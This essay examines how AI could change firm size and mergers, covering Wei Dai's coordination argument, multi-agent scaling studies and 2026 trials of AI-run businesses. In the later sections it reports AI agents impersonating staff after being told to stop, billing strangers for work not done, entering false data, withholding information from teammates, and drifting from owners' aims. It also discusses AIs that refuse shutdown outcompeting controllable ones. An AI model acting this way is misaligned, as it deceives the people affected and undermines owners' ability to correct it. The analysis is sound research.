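In 1985 Williamson asked why a large firm cannot leave its divisions alone and step in only when that would help. A firm that did this would do at least as well as its divisions would as separate firms. He answered that the owners cannot credibly promise to stay out. They will be tempted to interfere or to shift costs between divisions, and a manager who expects this has less reason to work hard than someone who owns the business.

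### Wei Dai's argument

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AI would remove most of these costs. Many of them arise because people in a firm want different things. Employees hide mistakes, managers compete for budgets, and the firm pays auditors to check on both. If every worker were an AI that reliably tried to do what the chief executive wanted, they could ask one another for information and trust the answers. Companies could then grow much larger. Considering only economic output, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not control everything.

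*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* lists several gains from size, including spread-out fixed costs, larger networks and better pricing between monopolies. As an example of the pricing gain, suppose one monopoly makes a component and another turns it into a product. The only cost to either firm is what the second pays for the component, and the number of customers is 100 minus the product's price in dollars. The component maker earns the most by charging $50. The second firm then charges $75 and sells 25 units, and the two together earn $1,875. A merged firm would charge $50, sell 50 units and earn $2,500, so both the owners and the customers would be better off.

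Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling but thought it left out some obstacles to coordination. In Shah's experience of large companies, the main difficulty was that the plan was too big and complicated for any one person to understand. Workers who all want the same thing still have to tell one another what they know. Wei Dai replied that a company with fully loyal managers could run each division almost like a separate firm, while the chief executive looked for the rare cases where coordination is worthwhile. The economist Robin Hanson had described running divisions this way.

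This is very close to the arrangement Williamson thought would fail. Loyal AI managers would work just as hard without owning their divisions, which answers half of Williamson's objection, but a human owner might still interfere. Shah also argued that if each division became the only supplier of what it makes, the company would have no competitor to compare that division with and might not notice that it was inefficient. Shah eventually agreed that conflicts of interest probably cost firms more than communication does. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had written that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

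Shah also pointed out that conflicts of interest could return if a firm used many AI systems, each trained for its own task. Dai agreed, and expected competition to favour a single general system for that reason.

They disagreed more about politics. Shah expected existing institutions to keep companies from becoming too powerful, and worried more about governments. Dai noted that American law bans mergers that reduce competition, but that the ban might not cover a merger of two monopolies in different industries. Dai also thought that countries that allowed such mergers would outgrow those that did not, and recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed to be catching up. Dai acknowledged that this example is also a warning against predicting the future from economic theory. Shah doubted that countries would face strong pressure to allow them,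 because a country with a less efficient economy does not disappear as a bankrupt firm does.

### How much larger could firms become?

An illustrative model shows how the limit on firm size depends on coordination costs. Two firms each have *n* workers, who may be people or AI systems. Each firm pays a fixed cost *F* and a coordination cost of *cn*², because the number of pairs of workers who might need to consult each other grows roughly as *n*².

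Cost of two separate firms: 2*F* + 2*cn*²

Cost of one merged firm: *F* + *c*(2*n*)² = *F* + 4*cn*²

Merging saves *F* and adds 2*cn*² in coordination costs, so firms gain only if *F* is greater than 2*cn*². With *F* = 200 and *c* = 0.01, each firm must have fewer than 100 workers. If coordination becomes a hundred times cheaper, this limit rises only tenfold, to 1,000, because coordination costs grow with the square of a firm's size.

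A tenfold increase can still transform an industry. Suppose sixteen firms have 80 workers each. At the higher coordination cost, they merge in pairs and stop at eight firms, because merging two firms of 160 would save 200 but add 512 in coordination costs. At the lower cost, they keep merging until one firm remains, because even the last merger, between two firms of 640, saves 200 and adds only 82 in coordination costs.

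The assumption that coordination costs grow with the square of size matters even more than the value of *c*. If they grew only in proportion to the number of workers, merging would add no coordination cost and would always pay. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, compare two ways of connecting AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. If 100 agents can all talk to one another, they have 4,950 possible links, compared with about 100 if each talks only to a central coordinator. A human firm can also use a central coordinator, but that person soon has too much to read. An AI coordinator could read far more, though it too would have a limit.

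### Contracts instead of mergers

AI could also make deals between separate firms cheaper. Suppose two firms can share the fixed cost by contract, for example by jointly paying to train one model, at a transaction cost of *t*. Together they pay *F* + 2*cn*² + *t*, which is less than the merged firm's cost whenever *t* is below 2*cn*². With 50 workers each and *c* = 0.01, 2*cn*² is 50, so the firms should merge if *t* is 60 and sign a contract if *t* is 40.

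| Arrangement (*F* = 200, *n* = 50) | Total cost | Total cost if *c* and *t* both fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, no deal | 450 | 400.5 |
| Merged | 300 | 201 |
| Contract, *t* = 60 at first | 310 | 201.1 |
| Contract, *t* = 40 at first | 290 | 200.9 |

Cheaper coordination leads to more mergers only if coordination costs fall by a larger proportion than transaction costs. If both fall by the same proportion, the choice between merger and contract does not change. If AI halved coordination costs but cut transaction costs by nine-tenths, firms that would have merged at *t* = 60 would sign a contract instead, because *t* would fall to 6 and the extra cost of merging only to 25.

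Coase made the same point about the telephone. It could make firms larger by lowering the cost of managing people at a distance, but he noted that most inventions also lower the cost of using markets, so their effect on firm size depends on which cost falls more.

The monopolies in the pricing example could also get their extra $625 without merging. The component maker could supply components at cost in return for a fixed yearly fee. Firms already sign contracts like this, but they have to agree on the fee, and each knows things about its own business that the other does not.

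AI agents might make such bargaining much cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi, John Horton and colleagues expect agents that buy and sell for people to reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and writing contracts. They also warn that offers that are cheap to make could flood a market. Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search tool worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. These models were probably poor guides to what agents can do a year later, but the results show that agents that negotiate cheaply may still negotiate badly.

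In *Transformative AI and Firms*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) discuss how AI could change the main theories of why firms exist. Williamson's theory emphasizes opportunism, the risk that a trading partner will exploit a gap in the contract. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that this risk may matter less if machines carry out most transactions. That is far from certain, because even if a firm's AI is very good at spotting a partner's tricks, the partner's AI might be just as good at finding gaps to exploit.

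The chapter also discusses trade secrets. Firms sometimes avoid outsourcing because a supplier could learn how their product works. If AI lets every competitor figure that out anyway, keeping the work in-house no longer protects the secret, and firms may as well outsource it. The chapter offers research questions rather than a forecast, and its arguments could support either larger or smaller firms. One argument is that a single founder with many AI workers could build a very valuable company, although rivals with the same AI could copy it.

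### Does AI answer Hayek?

Another argument against very large organizations concerns knowledge. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot have much of the necessary knowledge. A shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a delivery, and a shipping agent knows which ship is half empty. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words and soon goes out of date. Prices let people act on it without sending it to anyone.

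Hayek was writing about whole economies, but headquarters has the same problem with its divisions. In another NBER chapter, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and because it lets headquarters process much more information at once.

Their model compares a chain of cafés owned by headquarters with one owned by the local managers. A manager who owns a café has a stronger reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because that knowledge would still earn money if the manager fell out with headquarters. But headquarters can make the cafés work better together. In the model, λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of that effort's value that would remain if the manager worked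 alone.

If the manager's local knowledge cannot be passed to headquarters, the manager should own the café. Headquarters could not use the café without the manager, so owning it would only weaken the manager's incentive. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership is certain to be better for a chain of two cafés when λ > 1 + 3α.

For a chain of *N* cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only *K*, the condition becomes

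λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are ten cafés and α = 0.2. If headquarters can follow only five of them, coordination has to make effort about 2.5 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If it can follow all ten, 1.24 times is enough. Central ownership can still be better below these figures.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict from this that firms will grow larger, industries will become more concentrated and local managers will have less freedom. Their early evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to schedule when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and headquarters staff decided what each store would stock. Acquisitions that added a small firm to a larger one grew from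 43% of private equity buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. Computers probably made such combinations easier to manage, but cheap borrowing also encouraged buyouts in those years, so the rise is weak evidence of technology's effect.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why control might stay local. AI still handles rare situations badly when it has few examples to learn from. Signals take time to travel, which matters in high-speed trading and far more for a rover on Mars. Laws may require a human on site to make certain decisions. The technology that sends local knowledge to headquarters can also send headquarters' knowledge to the cafés, which could make independent ones more competitive.

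A firm that can transfer its knowledge can also sell it. A café owner could license sales data and recipes to a chain and stay independent, much as AI developers have licensed their technology to larger companies. The model's assumption that no contract can specify the most important efforts largely rules this out. That assumption is reasonable for human managers, but it might not hold for AI managers whose work both sides could record and check.

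### Experiments with larger teams of AI agents

Researchers can measure how coordination changes with size by adding agents to a team. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), the largest such experiment of that year, suggests that AI teams can grow large before they stop improving. It asked teams of agents to rebuild complex programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. No agent was in charge. Each chose its own task, announced it on a shared board, and merged its code with the other agents' code.

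Software written by a single agent passed an average of 19.3% of the checks across the five hardest programs in the test. Teams of 8 reached 20.7%, teams of 32 reached 26.5%, and teams of 128 reached 28.8%. The researchers tested up to 1,024 agents on one program, the document converter pandoc, and the score rose from 33.9% for one agent to 50.9% for 128 and 55.1% for 1,024. The larger teams developed their own division of labour. In the largest, some agents specialized in merging other agents' code, and an agent with finished work would contact several of these specialists and give the work to the first to reply.

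The experiment fixed the time but not the computing used. Zhan and colleagues started the agents gradually, and the last of the 1,024 started after about an hour and three-quarters, but the full team still had roughly 800 times as many working hours as the single agent. It scored 1.6 times as high. That gain may justify the extra computing for an urgent job, but the results suggest that coordination or duplicated work used up most of the extra effort.

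Teams of AI agents often do no better than a single agent given the same amount of computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organization. On average the teams did 0.3% worse. Their results ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on planning tasks in the game Minecraft. The financial work was easy to divide, with one agent reading company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft each step depended on the one before, so the extra agents mostly repeated work that a single agent could do in three moves.

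Teams seldom helped when one agent could already complete more than about 45% of the tasks. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, treats this threshold as a practical rule rather than a general law. The programs in the *Agensh* experiment fit this rule because a single agent scored well below 45% on average. In coding, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

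Kim and colleagues also estimated how quickly the work of coordination grows. The number of reasoning steps a team needed was about

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

where *n* is the number of agents. One agent needed about 7 steps, and the formula predicts 157 for ten. The exponent is below the 2 in the merger model. If coordination costs grew at this slower rate, with *F* = 200 and *c* = 0.01 as before, merging would pay for firms with up to about 270 workers each instead of 100. But the estimate comes from averages for very small teams of 2025 models, so it is a poor guide to organizations of thousands.

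Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and counted the tokens they used. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which the researchers call the optimum. But the total rose with every agent added, so a team of eight still used more tokens than a single agent building the same application. This part of the study did not measure whether larger teams built better applications.

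*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing Hayek's problem. It divided data among 2 to 100 agents, which had to exchange messages to find an answer that depended on all of it. With one model, even pairs of agents had success rates 15% to 49% lower than a single agent with all the data, and teams of 50 had rates 80% to 100% lower on the harder tasks. The agents often collected the right information but failed to put it together. These results count against large teams, but they support centralizing the data in one agent, which did best. That advantage lasts only while one agent can read all the data at once.

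A team of identical agents also has less variety than its size suggests. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculate how many independent opinions a team of *N* agents is worth:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree. If ρ is 0.85, thirty agents are worth about 1.2 independent ones. That is roughly what Bertalanič and Fortuna found when thirty copies of a small model debated difficult multiple-choice questions. Mixing different models helped, while changing how the copies communicated did not. Dai's argument relies on copies wanting the same things, but copies also tend to make the same mistakes. An organization that mixed models to avoid this might bring back some of the conflicts Dai hoped to remove.

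Hierarchy can also make AI teams less efficient. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), an AI manager with the power to send work back for revision raised token use by 51.5% without improving the reports by any measure. The revised reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could", and each round of revision made them slightly less clear. The loss resembles the one Williamson described, even though the agents had no careers to protect.

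Shared instructions do not guarantee cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups of agents told to maximize the group's revenue. When the groups grew from 10 agents to 20, a measure of efficiency fell from 44.6% to 18.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini. Overall, o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several of the more capable models withheld information from other agents though they gained nothing by it.

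These results count against Dai's assumption that AI workers with a common goal would tell one another what they know, though newer models may cooperate better, especially if developers train them to work in teams. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, small rewards for sharing information fixed much of the problem in the models that had been withholding it. If a merged AI organization had to reward its own agents for sharing what they know, it would bring some of the costs of a market inside the firm.

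## What would one AI-run organization gain by absorbing another?

An AI-run organization would have reason to buy a rival only for things it could not get more cheaply another way. Human firms face the same choice, but their plants and experienced staff are hard to copy. Much of what an AI-run organization holds would be software, which anyone with access can copy quickly. No AI-run organization is known to have bought another, so the answer rests mostly on argument, with some evidence from small trials.

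### What a target could hold

Suppose an AI-run organization is considering buying a rival whose assets would be worth $125 million to it. It will not pay more for any asset than the cheapest alternative would cost. The figures in this example are invented.

| Asset | Worth to the acquirer | Cheapest alternative | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | $30m | Do without them and use its own model, which is nearly as good | $2m |
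| Memory and records | $25m | Rebuild them by collecting similar data for two years | $18m |
| Computing hardware | $40m | Order new chips | $38m |
| Customers | $20m | Win them with advertising and lower prices | $15m |
| Licences and legal rights | $10m | Apply for its own | $6m |

The acquirer would pay at most $79 million, nearly half of it for hardware. If it could legally copy the records for $1 million, its limit would fall to $62 million.

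A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The AI-run businesses that researchers tested in 2026 used models from outside developers, so they had no weights of their own to sell. An organization that had trained its own model could license the weights to several rivals and keep using them, which a steelmaker cannot do with a furnace. Buying the weights outright therefore makes sense mainly for an acquirer that wants to stop others from using them.

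Memory and records include what the AI has written down about customers, suppliers and past decisions, as well as its standing instructions. If two organizations rent the same model, these account for most of the difference between their routines. But the records may be poor. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a Stockholm café. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. An Andon Labs employee attributed this to Mona forgetting old orders once they no longer fitted in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

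A buyer of an AI-run organization would get only the routines that the AI had stored and could find again. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded Luna of a policy it had written itself.

Hardware cannot be in two places at once, so a rival has to buy it, rent it or do without. Chips are fairly easy to sell on their own, so a target whose assets are mostly chips is a good candidate for liquidation. A data centre with a working power supply is harder to replace, because a new grid connection can take years.

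The acquirer gains customers under contract, but they can leave when their contracts expire, or sooner. Licences such as bank charters and drug approvals require someone else's consent, so an AI-run organization cannot reproduce them with more computing. An acquirer that cannot wait for its own licences may buy the whole company and keep it as a subsidiary, which often leaves the subsidiary's licences in place.

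So far these legal rights belong to human companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes the same arrangement at the café. A buyer of either business would have to negotiate with Andon Labs.

### Patel's fully automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a hypothetical company in which AIs do all the work, including management. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu and was only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay assumes AIs that can do almost anything a person can, so the failures of today's agents do not refute it.

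An AI-run company could copy its best engineer a million times, with the engineer's skills and tacit knowledge intact, or copy a whole team that works well together. Copies of a single AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers at Google. A central AI would also send out specialized versions of itself and absorb what they learn through written summaries, exchanges of internal data or direct changes to its own weights.

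Patel expects copying to matter most for selection among whole firms. The writer Gwern Branwen had asked why the most efficient corporation does not clone itself until its descendants run every industry, and answered that corporations are made up of people, who can't be copied. An AI-run firm would not have this problem because its AIs could be copied.

A simple calculation shows how much difference that could make. Suppose a firm with better methods starts with 1% of an industry and grows 10% a year relative to its rivals. It reaches half the industry after

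ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48 years.

If copying lets the firm double in size relative to its rivals every year, it will grow 128-fold relative to them in seven years. Its rivals could copy its methods too, if they could discover them.

The successful firm can grow this way without buying anyone. Patel asks why a firm would pay another company's markup when it could do the same job with copies of its own workers. Data and intellectual property are the exception. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or copy their equivalents, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data used to train it. If this is right, AI-run firms would buy one another mainly for data and legal rights.

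*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history not offered as a forecast, also describes data driving consolidation. In it, the biggest companies know the most about which management practices work, so they are best placed to start new firms and grow into conglomerates. Regulators then break up the monopolies, with less loss of efficiency than in the human era. The smaller loss is plausible because each piece of a divided company could keep a full copy of the models and records, whereas an experienced human team has to go to one side or be split.

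### Keeping the target's workers or replacing them

Patel's assumptions allow two opposite outcomes when one such firm buys another. In the first, the acquirer keeps the target's AI workers exactly as they were, with their memory, instructions and tools. None of them would resign, though the staff of acquired start-ups often do. The acquirer could also store a backup of the whole team and restart it ten years later. The target's routines would then survive the purchase more completely than routines ever have in a human firm.

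Or the acquirer could shut down all of the target's workers on the first day, give their jobs to its own copies, and keep only the hardware and contracts. The target's routines would end as completely as in a liquidation, although any count of exits would record an acquisition.

Replacing people is slow and expensive, so human acquirers often tolerate routines slightly worse than their own, but AI-run acquirers might not. Suppose the target's agents earn $100 million a year. The acquirer's own agents would earn $96 million in the same jobs, but using one system throughout would save $6 million, so replacing the target's agents would gain the acquirer $2 million a year. If the change meant recruiting and training people for $50 million, it would take 25 years to pay for itself, and the acquirer would leave the team alone. With AI workers the change might cost almost nothing, so a small advantage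 on either side could determine whether the acquirer keeps nearly all of the target or almost none of it.

An acquirer could also try to gain the target's knowledge by giving its records to the acquirer's own agents. This may work less well than expected, because notes that one model wrote for itself can be as hard for another to understand as the private shorthand that pairs of people developed in Weber and Camerer's merger experiment. A large archive also may not fit in the context window.

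A little evidence suggests that the model running a business is easy to replace. Anthropic ran a small shop in its San Francisco office with a version of Claude as the shopkeeper, and the shop lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the shop a newer model, among other changes, and the business continued. But its owner stayed the same, so this was closer to changing a manager than to an acquisition.

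### Trials of AI-run businesses in 2026

None of the year's trials tested a sale, and few of the businesses would have attracted a buyer. In the most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three AI models each started five businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a service that arranged calls from Santa. Each of the fifteen businesses lost between $18 and $503.

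In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a bank account and web hosting. The agents could launch sub-agents but could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. Together the businesses made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little.

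Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711. That is about $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Costs like these would make an established customer base one of the better reasons to buy a rival, although new businesses often lose money on their first customers.

Results from simulations are more favourable. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where agents run a simulated vending machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Its successor sold nothing in three days with real customers. The comparison is not fair, but it suggests that success in a simulation is weak evidence of success in a real business.

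The café has lasted much longer. It opened in mid-April with a budget of $21,000, and within about a month had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. In November it still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. An ordinary owner might have closed it by then, but Andon Labs keeps it open as an experiment, so its survival is little evidence of whether a similar business would close, be sold or survive in the market.

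Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) uses the word "bankrupt" loosely, to describe an earlier AI-run vending machine that reporters had talked into giving away all its stock. The machine failed as part of an experiment, and no company went through bankruptcy court.

### Merging goals instead of buying a rival

An acquisition normally puts the acquirer's aims in place of the target's. Wei Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) discusses an alternative in which both sets of aims survive. Two AIs with different goals could merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the agent tries to bring about the outcome with the highest score. If *A* and *B* are the two functions, the successor would maximize

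*w* × *A* + (1 − *w*) × *B*,

where the weight *w* is how much *A*'s goal counts.

Suppose one organization wants to advance medicine and the other to explore space, and they compete for 100 units of resources. Each spends 20 on outbidding the other and guarding against it. That leaves 60, or 30 each. If progress towards either goal is the square root of the resources spent on it, each scores √30, or about 5.5.

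If they merge, building and checking the successor costs 10, which leaves 90. With equal weights, each goal gets 45 and scores about 6.7, so both gain. More generally, if medicine gets *x* units, the successor's best division satisfies

*x* ÷ (90 − *x*) = (*w* ÷ (1 − *w*))².

Both organizations gain if each goal gets more than 30 units, which requires a weight between about 0.41 and 0.59. An organization that would do better in open competition could insist on a larger weight.

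This example depends on progress rising with the square root of resources. If progress rose in direct proportion instead, the successor would give everything to whichever goal had even slightly more weight, so the two organizations would need a fixed division or a coin toss.

They would also have to trust the successor to serve both goals. If the medical organization thinks there is a chance *p* that the successor will secretly serve only space exploration, its expected score from merging is (1 − *p*) × 6.7. Once *p* exceeds about 18%, it does better by refusing. The space organization has a reason to misstate its goals or exaggerate how well it would do alone. Inspecting each other's software could help, but nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights.

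Even honest organizations might not agree on a weight, because medicine does best at 0.59 and space at 0.41. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each have private information about what a deal is worth to them, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without a subsidy. Faster bargaining would not solve this problem, but revealing the private information would.

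To me the most serious difficulty is one that Dai's proposal assumes away.

Today's AI systems have no written utility function to combine. Their behaviour comes from training, instructions and context. Researchers can average the weights of two models that began as the same model, but this does not average their goals.

Even if two organizations agreed on a written goal, they could still disagree about which model should carry it out. In Andon Labs' trial, all three models aimed for profit but pursued it differently. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude refused to enter a false one and GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf.

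### If the target has drifted from its owners' aims

An AI-run organization might gradually come to pursue something its owners do not want, and they could easily miss it. Patel expects the gap between managers and shareholders to widen, because AI managers would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do now. Profits and losses would still expose a firm that wasted money, but they would not reveal a change in goals that was profitable.

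Liquidation ends the drift if people have the power to order it and can find every running copy. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431, mostly for work that the model Qwen 3.8 had not done. They earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the accounts, which it could do because it controlled them. The instruction did not mention honesty, so the trial may show careless instructions rather than drift.

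Closing those businesses did not change the models, which other companies can still use. Liquidation therefore removes a fault in one organization's memory or instructions, but not a fault in a model it shares with others.

Absorption can correct drift if the acquirer is itself well directed, notices the problem and replaces whatever causes it. New instructions may not be enough. PYMNTS reports that the agent Mona impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, and after being told to stop, did it again under a different colleague's name. Replacing the agent and its memory would be more reliable, but would also discard the routines that may have been the reason for the purchase.

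An acquirer that keeps the target's workers, or trains its own models on their output, could also take on the drift. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model could pick up another's traits from data that seemed unrelated to them. For example, a model trained on number sequences from a model that liked owls came to prefer owls too. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. Checking the target's records for suspicious content might therefore miss the drift, especially if both organizations used the same developer's model.

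A merger of goals would preserve the drift. With equal weights in the earlier example, the successor would spend half its resources on the drifted goal. Human control would be harder to combine than goals. Dai argues that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not, or with one that answers to people in a different way. The successor would have to either obey a shutdown order or refuse it. An ordinary acquisition avoids this problem by giving control to the acquirer's owners. However, AIs that could merge freely might gain an advantage over those that people can stop.

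Dai also doubts that existing law would protect people in such a world. Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely alongside far more capable machines if both relied on the same laws to keep the peace. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their goals would not need laws among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to maintain them. Today's merger control would not provide that protection either, because regulators do not check whether the combined organization still does what its owners want.
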